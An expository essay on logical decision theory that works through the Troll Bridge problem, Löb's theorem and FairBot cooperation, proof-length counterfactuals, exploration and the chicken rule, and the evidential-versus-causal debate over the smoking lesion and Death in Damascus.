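Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

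1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0.
4. PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10 and also that crossing gives something else. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves "not cross".
5. From "not cross", PA also proves "cross → U=+10", because the "if" part is false. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it finds one. So PA proves "cross".
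6. PA has now proved both "cross" and "not cross", so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. So if PA proves φ, then crossing does lead to −10, which is what φ says. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

PA also proves that staying gives 0. If PA is consistent, it proves nothing better about crossing, and the agent stays.

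Demski's summary skips a step by going directly from the conflicting conditionals to the inconsistency of PA. "If I cross, I get −10" and "if I cross, I get +10" don't contradict each other; together they imply only that the agent doesn't cross. A commenter on the post supplied the missing argument, which is step 5 above.

Another commenter, Stuart, noticed that Demski supposes the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem while that supposition is still in force. This isn't valid in general. If it were, we could always go from "if A, then □B → B" to "if A, then B". Let B be a contradiction and let A be "PA is consistent", which is another way of writing □B → B. The premise is then trivially true, and the conclusion would be that PA is inconsistent. We can repair the proof by supposing first that φ is provable and only then that the agent crosses, as above. Both suppositions are discharged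 before we apply Löb's theorem.

Replacing PA with some other theory wouldn't help much. For Löb's theorem to apply to an agent's beliefs, the agent must be able to form the self-referring sentence used in the proof, and its beliefs must obey the same three rules as provability in PA (Ahrenbach 2024, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*). The usual logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy and game theory obey those rules, and Ahrenbach argues that any human-like reasoner can form such sentences.

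Demski thinks the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has a proof that the bridge would blow up. He is also troubled that the agent seems to reason as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to its decision to stay. The bridge is safe only if the agent's own logic is consistent, which the agent can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no way to cross.

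### The proof-length conjecture

Eisenstat devised the problem to refute Scott Garrabrant's proposal for using proof length to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

The idea is attractive because it gives the right answer in the simplest form of the five-and-ten problem, where the correct conditional about the $10 has a much shorter proof than the spurious one. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but they couldn't find a counterexample and started calling it the "Trolljecture".

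Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. Nobody has a definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence", so he used the phrase to point at intuitions that people seem to share. He also offered the conjecture only as a sufficient condition, so a consequence could be legitimate without having the shorter proof.

In Eisenstat's counterexample, action 1 gives U=10 if PA is consistent and U=0 if it isn't, and action 2 gives U=5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "action 1 → U=10", and otherwise takes action 2. This is Troll Bridge with different numbers, and the same argument shows that PA proves "action 1 → U=0". PA has no proof of "action 1 → U=10", so the proof of the bad conditional is shorter by any measure.

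The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Both implications seem wrong, since PA is consistent and action 1 then yields 10. Eisenstat allows that someone might be less sure and prefer to give each outcome some probability. Even so, it would be surprising if the correct account of counterfactuals gave probability 1 to the less plausible outcome.

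Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n characters, which answers the objection that it makes no sense to compare a proof with one that doesn't exist. By simulating the whole search, PA can then prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, and so prove "action 1 → U=10", because the "if" part is false. That proof must be longer than n characters, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof of "action 1 → U=0" grows only with the logarithm of n, because the argument is nearly the same for every n and writing down n takes only about log n digits. With a large enough limit, the bad conditional has a far shorter proof than the good one.

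*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding premises. The revised test starts from both "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". These premises contradict each other, so they imply everything, but some consequences have shorter proofs than others. The proof of 10 is short because it only requires reading the world's code, while the proof of 0 first has to establish Gödel's second theorem. The test therefore gives the intuitive answer here, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well. It was meant for assessing an agent from outside, and its proposer made no claim about what an agent would do if it used the test for its own decisions. Later, *Counterfactual Induction* built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction.

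### From the act back to its cause

Every step in these proofs is valid. The dispute is about whether the agent should base its decision on the conclusion, and it centres on the inference from "the agent crosses" to "the agent's search found a proof".

Eisenstat calls this inference causally backwards, because it goes from the action to the search when the search causes the action. Under Pearl's method, one would cut the link between them, set the action to "cross", and leave the result of the search alone. The search would still have failed, and nothing would suggest that PA was inconsistent. An agent that reasoned this way could expect +10, or weigh +10 against −10 if it doubted PA's consistency.

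Nobody knows how to cut such a link in logic. The result of the search and the action that follows from it are both mathematical facts, and an ordinary implication between them has no causal direction. Eisenstat concludes that we don't yet have a good logical counterpart to Pearl's method. A commenter on Demski's post suggested adding a causal ordering to logic, so that an agent would accept a proof about an action only if the action provably caused the utility. This proposal describes what we would like to have but doesn't explain where the ordering would come from.

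The backward inference is valid for an observer. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, so "cross → U=−10" correctly describes what one would learn from seeing the agent cross. Demski says that proof-based agents treat their actions as if they were observations, which is why he classes them with EDT and compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion. On this reading, the agent has made no logical mistake but has used a conditional where it needed a counterfactual.

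### Is the agent being reasonable?

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English: Suppose I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that my logic is consistent. But then my logic is inconsistent, and the bridge will blow up, so I'd better not cross.

Demski accepts this paraphrase and agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological. He still doubts the reasoning because he thinks an agent should work out the consequences of an action before deciding that only a fool would take it. In his example, a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. The player therefore expects to bungle them and rejects the winning move.

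The commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day might take an odd-looking idea as a sign of a bad day and play more carefully. Demski conceded this but still objects when the reasoning is circular, with the player calling the move dumb only because dumb moves would follow it, and expecting dumb moves only because this one is dumb.

It's less clear whether Troll Bridge is circular in that way. Demski came to think that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane, because the agent has an independent reason to distrust crossing. It can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it never takes unproven risks, so if it found itself crossing, something would have gone wrong. This defends the agent's choice well but its belief less well, because being unable to prove that the bridge is safe is a reason to stay but isn't evidence that the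 bridge would blow up. Demski doesn't extend the defence to agents that can weigh risks.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory go further and say that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. One commenter compared the agent to a rolling ball. If the ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense PA's consistency depends on the ball. It depends on the agent in the same way, because PA would be inconsistent if the agent did something PA had ruled out. Demski doesn't find this absurd in itself, but he objects that the agent is sure the bridge will collapse merely because it thinks so, and that agents who think like this do badly. He says his verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether the agent is being unreasonable about this kind of control.

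### What if the agent crosses by default?

Stuart also objected that the proof depends on an arbitrary detail of the agent's code, namely that the agent stays when its search is inconclusive. If the code made it cross instead, the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and step 3 of the Löbian proof would fail.

Demski has two answers. First, it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, because there seems to be no general way to choose the right default in advance. Second, the troll can be changed so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default, which is also a dumb reason to cross. The proof then works again. If the agent crosses by default, the troll blows up the bridge. If it crosses because of a proof, the earlier argument shows that PA is inconsistent, so the troll again blows up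 the bridge.

The objection that the agent thinks it controls the consistency of PA no longer applies with the new troll. The agent still refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity, and it still reaches that conclusion by circular reasoning.

Adjusting the troll to fit each agent might seem unfair, so Demski says the troll should count a reason as dumb only if the decision theory's supporters would agree. Someone who thinks agents should act on proofs has to agree that acting on proofs from an inconsistent theory is a mistake. Crossing by default is less clearly a mistake, so the original troll is the stronger example.

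Stuart then described an agent that checks every possible utility from the highest down, so that its default never matters, and thought the proof wouldn't work for this agent. Demski worked through the cases and showed that it does, and Stuart agreed. The objection therefore fails for agents that compare all their options.

### The same theorem can make programs cooperate

Löb's theorem also has a use that doesn't seem paradoxical. Two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and each can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy whose code has one added comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs without this weakness. The best-known one, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it,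 and otherwise defects.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate. This isn't obvious, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

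*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a short proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ.

Both proofs rely on a sentence that would be true if it were provable. In FairBot's case, the sentence describes what the programs do. They find the proof and cooperate, and anyone watching can see that the sentence is true. On the bridge, the sentence is about an action that the agent avoids because of the proof, so nobody sees whether the sentence was a good guide to the action's consequences. FairBot also can't be harmed by trusting its proof if PA proves only truths, because it then never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

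The cooperation result makes it harder to say what is wrong with the agent on the bridge. Critch imagines two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. CDT would recommend printing "defect", as it does for two identical programs. Critch replies that no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, because the FairBot would have had to prove something false. One program's action is therefore evidence about the other's, even though neither causes the other, and it seems to be a mistake to ignore this. Yet the agent on the bridge seems to go wrong by relying on a non-causal connection, the one between its action and the consistency of PA. A rule against all non-causal inferences would get the agent across the bridge, but it would also rule out Critch's reply.

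### Limits on proof length

As described, FairBot and the agent on the bridge may both search for a proof forever. A commenter on Demski's post wondered whether Löb's theorem applies to a real program, which can prove only finitely many things. Demski replied that a limited prover can still prove a version of the theorem about itself, under some extra assumptions, and cited Critch's paper.

Let □ₘp mean "p has a proof of at most m characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs whose search limit is k. Critch shows that if m grows fast enough with k, and PA proves, for every k, that □ₘp(k) → p(k), then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The required growth rate depends on how much longer a proof gets when PA has to verify it. If it gets longer by at most a constant factor, m only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

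The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while counting characters. PA proves each step once for all k, and substituting a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large enough k, the total stays within the search limit k, so two FairBots with that limit cooperate. Critch extends this to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation and has a search limit large enough for the length of the other's code.

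Critch expected the increase in length to be roughly proportional for practical systems but didn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and shows that this bound is sufficient. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the bounded theorem and the cooperation result. The Lean code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and about 96,000 of them are for the degree-16 bound.

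*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) had already formalized the games between nine such programs in Lean. Its AI pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 results without help.

Nobody has worked out how large the search limit must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks how much longer the proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem must be than the proof of its premise. A related question keeps Duclaux and colleagues from settling 9 of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs. In those cases, one program has to prove that another program's search fails. Whether it can do so within its limit depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction. The troll's question is the same, but with no limit on length. The system can always prove the limited version by checking the finitely many proofs up to that length,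 but nobody knows how long the shortest proof of it is.

The same project found a spurious counterfactual among these programs. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch and two colleagues had written in 2022 that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, once its search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone. Their argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour. Any proof that DIMCID defects can easily be turned into a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", because it shows that "I cooperate" is false. Finding that second proof makes DIMCID defect. So if it is provable that DIMCID defects, then it does defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its defection is provable.

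A related program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate". No opponent can exploit it, because cooperating makes the "if" part true, so the opponent must cooperate too. DIMCID makes the "if" part of its own conditional false by acting on it, so that conditional is true whatever the opponent does.

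## Does weighing probabilities or trying the action get an agent across?

*Troll Bridge* includes a version of the problem for agents that weigh risks, and they stay off the bridge, as agents that act only on proofs do. The refusal is easier to explain for a proof-based agent, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross without a proof, as long as it thinks the bridge is probably safe.

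### An agent that weighs the risks

The agent follows EDT, and its probabilities respect logic, which here means that it gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. As long as PA is consistent, this is the same as giving probability 1 to anything PA proves. We also assume that it gives some positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute. Since an action with probability zero has no conditional expectation, the agent needs a form of the chicken rule:

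1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if the two are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1. This is a dumb reason to cross, since rule 1 has nothing to do with whether crossing is a good idea. It is also closely related to the original troll's reason. Rule 1 applies only if PA has proved that the agent doesn't cross, and the agent then crosses anyway. PA can prove that this happens, so it would prove both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.

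The payoffs are still +10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. PA then refutes "the agent crosses and U is not −10", so the agent gives that combination probability zero. Unless P(cross) is itself zero, E(U | cross) is −10.
3. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Staying provably gives 0, which is better than −10, so rule 3 can't be the reason. The agent must have crossed because of rule 1.
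4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if φ is provable, φ is true. PA can check this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The agent respects logic, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, and it stays.

To see how bad this decision is, suppose the agent is 99% sure that rule 1 doesn't apply. An ordinary estimate of the value of crossing would be

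0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

With these payoffs, crossing is worthwhile whenever the bridge is more likely than not to hold. Making the explosion less harmful doesn't get the agent across. If the explosion's payoff were −0.000001 instead of −10, the same proof would still work, and the agent would still prefer the 0 it gets by not crossing. Yet with that payoff, a one in five million chance of a safe crossing would be enough to justify trying.

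The agent can be 99% sure that rule 1 doesn't apply and also certain that crossing would be a disaster, because it expects to cross only if rule 1 applies. It therefore gives crossing a probability of 1%, and the bridge blows up in all of those cases. The conditional expectation leaves out the other 99% of cases, in which the agent stays, but the counterfactual expectation includes them. If we assume that the bridge would have held in those cases, the counterfactual expectation is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 10, which is again 9.8.

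Demski calls this agent's reasoning "absolutely circular". Given its code, the agent never does cross for a good reason, but that doesn't help defend it, because it is true only because the agent accepts the proof. Demski's defence of the proof-based agent doesn't help either, because this agent does take unproven risks.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also finds that the agent refuses to cross, whatever its prior beliefs. It suggests that the agent's counterfactual expectation should arguably equal its prior estimate of the value of crossing, which is 9.8 here. For that to hold, the agent would have to stop a proved statement from changing its estimate.

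### Agents that haven't found every proof

The agent above knows everything that PA proves, which no real agent does. One commenter on Demski's post thought that an agent with ordinary uncertainty about logic could decide to cross by relying on a rule of thumb that gives a 99% chance of crossing safely. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of the conclusion once it finds the Löbian proof, so the rule of thumb no longer matters.

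Another commenter saw a difficulty with this reply. If □φ means "PA proves φ", step 3 fails for a limited agent, which might cross because it hasn't yet found the proof. If □φ means "the agent's own search finds a proof of φ", step 3 works, but the argument needs Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem. Demski agreed that the second reading is correct, but warned that a limited search may not find the right proof.

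High probability isn't enough for the argument. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Demski reports an observation by Eisenstat that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "φ is provable" with "φ has probability at least 0.95". Part of the reason is that a conclusion can be less probable than its premises, whereas anything that follows from provable premises is itself provable. If an implication and its "if" part each have probability 0.95, the "then" part is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.90.

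### From the chicken rule to exploration

If the bridge is safe, an agent that sometimes crosses at random ought to find that out. But crossing at random is also crossing for some reason other than its being a good idea, so the troll can punish it. Demski connects the chicken rule to exploration through four rules:

- If you can prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If an action has probability zero, take it.
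- If an action has probability less than ε, take it.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

For an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the sentences PA refutes, the first two rules are the same. The third extends the second to actions that are merely unlikely. An agent has little experience of such actions, so its conditional expectations for them are probably poor, and dividing by a very small probability magnifies any error. The third rule gets its unpredictability from the agent's own probabilities, as in the exploration code that Garrabrant gave his agent. The fourth differs only in using an outside source of randomness.

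The rules also have similar purposes, since the chicken rule lets the agent reason about every action and exploration gives it experience of every action. But the chicken rule never triggers if PA is consistent, whereas an exploring agent sometimes actually crosses at random, and the troll then blows up the bridge.

Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, it explores with a small probability ε by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the three rules from before, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. Let φ now be "if the agent crosses in this round, U = −10".

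1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Unless PA is inconsistent, the agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can't have done so because crossing looked better, so either it was exploring or P(cross) was zero. Since the agent might always explore, P(cross) is zero only if PA is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
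5. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The agent now crosses only when it explores. If ε is 1%, it crosses in 0.5% of rounds, and its average payoff is −0.05. An agent that crossed by choice in every ordinary round would get 10 in 99% of rounds and −10 in 0.5%, for an average of 9.85.

Experience would support either a habit of crossing or a habit of staying. An agent that usually crosses by choice gets about 9.9 on average when it crosses, so its conditional expectation favors crossing again. If an agent crosses only when exploring, it gets −10 every time, and its conditional expectation favors staying. The Löbian proof rules out the habit of crossing, even if crossing has gone well so far.

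### Crossing safely until the proof turns up

An agent that uses a logical inductor doesn't know every proof from the start, so it may learn to cross before it finds the Löbian proof. Demski says that such an agent, with occasional exploration, might cross for a long time, reliably getting +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then stop crossing when it finds the proof. His post doesn't include a proof of this claim.

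He had sketched one for a related agent in an earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). In that version, staying is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. In round n, the agent chooses a policy using its logical inductor's beliefs at an early stage, f(n). The policy then determines the agent's action based on the inductor's more developed beliefs at stage n.

Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor has found a proof that crossing gives 0. If n is large enough, the inductor's beliefs at that stage reflect the proof, so the agent chooses a policy that stays. Any crossing must then be exploration, which the troll punishes, so crossing does give 0. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. A slower-growing f delays its discovery, but as long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds it.

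Demski said he hadn't checked this sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and trades to get the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as something is proved, the proof immediately wipes out that trader. In an ordinary logical inductor, prices move towards 100% quickly but not instantly. Demski expected much the same result there but could see how the difference might block the proof.

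*Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that agents whose prices jump to 100% probably end up refusing to cross, and that agents with ordinary logical inductors appear able to end up refusing too. The reason is that the rules limiting each trader's losses put no limit on buying shares in a proved sentence, since those purchases can't lose money. If a proof appeared that crossing leads to an explosion, even a small trader could bet enough on that sentence to overwhelm the rich trader. The agent would then believe the proof and not cross, which is the step the Löbian argument needs.

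The same loophole undermines the argument that a rich trader could keep an agent choosing the $5 bill forever, because a small trader could outbid the rich one once there was a proof that the $10 bill is worth $10. The post also describes a modified market that limits the size of bets and seems to let the agent cross, although the argument relies partly on an unproved conjecture about gambling. Whether an agent abandons a safe crossing therefore depends on how its market handles proofs.

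### Could the agent stop thinking in time?

A commenter on Demski's post proposed that the agent think "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I'll do fine if I cross", and then stop looking for proofs, since it does well until it finds the Löbian one. Demski asked what reasoning would lead it to stop. If the agent stops because it has considered the Löbian proof, it is already in trouble. The proof is also short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable.

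The commenter then suggested that an agent that finds a harmful proof could restore its earlier beliefs and mark that line of thought as forbidden. Demski objected that the agent might work out the forbidden conclusion by noticing that its reasoning had changed course. If it did forget, it could lose information it needed. Suppose a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this arrangement. An agent that discovers the arrangement and then forgets it no longer knows which action is rewarded, but can still be punished for choosing another.

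### Why a plain learner is a different case

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding some results of its actions and penalizing others. A typical reinforcement learner explores but doesn't reason about proofs, so it doesn't need the chicken rule. A troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the learner explores. If the learner initially expects crossing to turn out badly, it crosses only when exploring, and each explosion confirms that expectation.

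Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge. A learner that starts out thinking crossing is good crosses, gets +10 and keeps crossing. His later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives two tests for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must fail whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be some sense in which it could cross safely.

The learner's problem fails the first test, but a harsher troll could make it pass. This troll blows up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of successful crossings. A learner can only build that record by crossing safely, which the troll prevents, so every learner fails. But this version fails the second test, because the learner can't cross safely and isn't being foolish when it stays off the bridge. Demski compares the learner to someone who stops putting their hand in a fire after getting burned every time.

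*Musings on Exploration* argues that punishing exploration is unfair in general, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any learner. Some learners explore because they deliberately overestimate the value of untried actions, and others because they add a bonus for the information an action would bring. A troll could punish crossings made for either reason. The post compares punishing exploration to taking away randomized controlled trials, one of the main ways to find out what causes what, and says we shouldn't demand good results without them.

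This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about exploration from a learner's failure on the bridge. But it doesn't explain why the risk-weighing agent fails, since that agent never has to explore and already knows what the troll will do. It also doesn't explain why an agent should give up crossing by choice after many successes.

It isn't clear how to pose the problem for agents that don't respect logic. In the comments on his 2021 post, Demski says he doesn't consider such agents defective and can't name a decision problem on which they would do badly. But he thinks a highly capable reinforcement learner would probably reason logically internally, even if its training algorithm contains no logic. Training might remove whatever reasoning fails on the bridge, but we still wouldn't know what the correct reasoning is.

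### With or without the chicken rule

All the agents that fail in a real Troll Bridge use some version of the chicken rule. Removing the rule brings back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Demski thinks that spurious proofs are much more common than Troll Bridge, so dropping the rule would make matters worse.

Comments on *Musings on Exploration* discuss an agent that has the chicken rule but can decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge. What the agent would do if it found a proof about its own action affects what it can prove when there is no such proof, so it can't judge the rule only by what happens when the rule applies.

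Demski sees two other possibilities. One is that Troll Bridge is too hard, and we have to accept that agents will be vulnerable to it. The other is that we find a different way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps through a full account of logical counterfactuals.

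## When do the two expectations agree?

The smoking lesion is the standard case in which the two expectations disagree with no predictor involved. Some people are born with a lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An agent that would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether it has the lesion.

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer develops in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100.

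Smokers then make up 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the population, and half of them have the lesion. Only about 6% of non-smokers have it. The chance of cancer is therefore 50% for smokers and about 14.7% for non-smokers, which gives the conditional expectations:

E(U | smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

E(U | abstain) = −0.147 × 100 = −14.7

Making somebody smoke doesn't give them the lesion, so the counterfactual expectations use the cancer rate of the whole population, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%:

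E(U | do(smoke)) = 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −16

E(U | do(abstain)) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

EDT therefore recommends abstaining, and CDT recommends smoking. The two values for smoking differ because few non-smokers have the lesion. If they had smoked, they would have averaged 10 − 14.7 = −4.7, compared with −40 for actual smokers. CDT's advice is much less disputed here than in Newcomb's problem, since it seems foolish to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a lesion one already has or lacks.

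### The tickle defence

Now suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by causing an urge, and that the agent can tell whether it feels the urge. Let 87.5% of people with the lesion have the urge, and 12.5% of people without it. Of those with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without, 10% do, regardless of the lesion. These figures give the same smoking rates as before, but an agent that takes its urge into account gets different expectations:

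| | Feels the urge | Doesn't feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the lesion | 63.6% | 3.4% |
| Chance of cancer | 60.9% | 12.8% |
| Expected utility of smoking | −50.9 | −2.8 |
| Expected utility of abstaining | −60.9 | −12.8 |

The conditional and counterfactual expectations are now equal, and smoking comes out 10 ahead in both columns. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but the agent knows about the urge before it chooses, and given that knowledge, choosing to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion. Statisticians say that the urge "screens off" the lesion from the choice.

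The tickle defence of EDT holds that EDT gives the same advice as CDT once the agent takes account of what is driving its choice. In general, the two expectations agree for an agent that knows all the direct causes of its action. Any remaining variation in the action is then unrelated to anything else that matters to the outcome, much as in a randomized trial. As Demski puts it, EDT and CDT can differ only when the agent can't observe some direct cause of its decision.

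### What can an agent know about its own choice?

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has the information it needs. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his reasoning. A rational agent acts on its beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause can influence its action only by influencing those. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle, and let C be the hidden cause. Then

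P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

If the agent knows T, its action is no evidence about C, and so no evidence about the cancer that C causes. Eells also had to assume that C doesn't change the rule by which the agent decides.

This argument also casts doubt on the original case. Sjölander points out that if the lesion affects neither an agent's decision theory nor its beliefs about the population, it can make a difference only to people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. Either theory, together with those beliefs, already determines whether the agent smokes. An agent that knows it follows EDT therefore has little reason to apply the 80% and 20% figures to itself.

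Demski tried to repair the case with robots that don't know their own desires. Half the robots value smoking at +10 and the other half at −1. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys them whether they smoke or not, which lowers their utility by 100. Each robot uses its utility function in its calculations, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to the function or the calculations.

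Suppose these robots follow EDT with a little exploration. Those that dislike smoking smoke only when they explore. If those that like smoking smoked freely, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of being on the list, so they would stop. But they would start if they smoked no more often than the others, because smoking would then be no evidence. With these payoffs, they settle at smoking about one and a half times as often as the robots that dislike it. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, so its expected payoff from smoking is 10 − 60 = −50, the same as from abstaining. A CDT robot that likes smoking would smoke, because the list is already written.

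Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, and the obvious fix is to let the robots see their own desires. But some causes of an agent's choices are harder to reveal to it. An agent can read its own code and still not know the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. The chicken rule and exploration make this worse, because they work by keeping the agent unsure what it will do. An agent that needs them can't also have all the self-knowledge that Eells's argument requires.

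### Choosing what still looks best

CDT can go wrong here too, by ignoring what a choice reveals. In another of Demski's examples, a forgetful football fan can't remember their favourite team, but nearly always buys the right team's mug on impulse. Say there are five teams, the right mug is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, and the fan's purchases are right 90% of the time. Given that the fan buys a mug, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. CDT holds the fan's beliefs about the teams fixed, so each mug has a one in five chance of being right. Its expected value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so a fan who follows CDT doesn't buy one.

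One remedy is to use the news that a choice brings, but to compare the options by their counterfactual expectations. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best after the agent has updated on choosing it. Formally, a is ratifiable if no alternative b has a higher value of

E(U | do(A=b)), computed with the probabilities P(· | A=a).

If the fan learns that they have chosen the red mug, red is probably their team's colour, and switching looks worse. Every mug is therefore ratifiable. Buying nothing is also ratifiable, which shows that several options can pass the test, and the test then gives no way to choose between them.

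The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make EDT agree with CDT, and in Newcomb's problem it does. An agent that has settled on one box thinks the opaque box is probably full, but sees that taking both would bring another $1,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that has settled on both boxes thinks the opaque box is probably empty and sees that taking only that one would lose $1,000.

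Sometimes no action passes. Death has an appointment with a traveller tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by predicting where the traveller will be. The traveller is in Damascus. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, the conditional expectations are 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing, so EDT stays and saves the fare. But a traveller who has settled on either option would rather switch, because he expects Death to be in the city he has chosen. Some causal decision theorists recommend choosing at random and fleeing with a probability a little below one half, because the traveller then has no reason to prefer either city.

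Jeffrey and Eells said little about how a deliberating agent gets from its first beliefs to its final ones. Brian Skyrms modelled the process for Newcomb's problem. The agent leans towards whichever option has the higher conditional expectation, and as it becomes surer of its choice, the choice gives it less evidence about what is in the box. From many starting points, the agent gets stuck almost sure that it will take one box, at a point where the remaining correlation makes the two options look equally good, so it never reaches two-boxing.

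Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks why the agent should stop deliberating when the two options look equally good. If its choice still provides evidence, the agent has more to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the correlation keeps fading at that point, which breaks the tie in favour of two boxes, so every starting point leads to two-boxing. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the correlation fades completely, which Huttegger defends only for agents whose beliefs, desires and decision rule fully determine what they do.

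Even complete fading doesn't guarantee agreement with CDT. Khan applies Huttegger's model to the traveller, assuming that the probabilities of Death being in Aleppo given staying and given fleeing move towards each other at the same rate. If the two probabilities add up to more than 0.9 at the start, the traveller ends up certain to stay, and if they add up to less, certain to flee. If Death is 99% accurate, they start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so the traveller stays.

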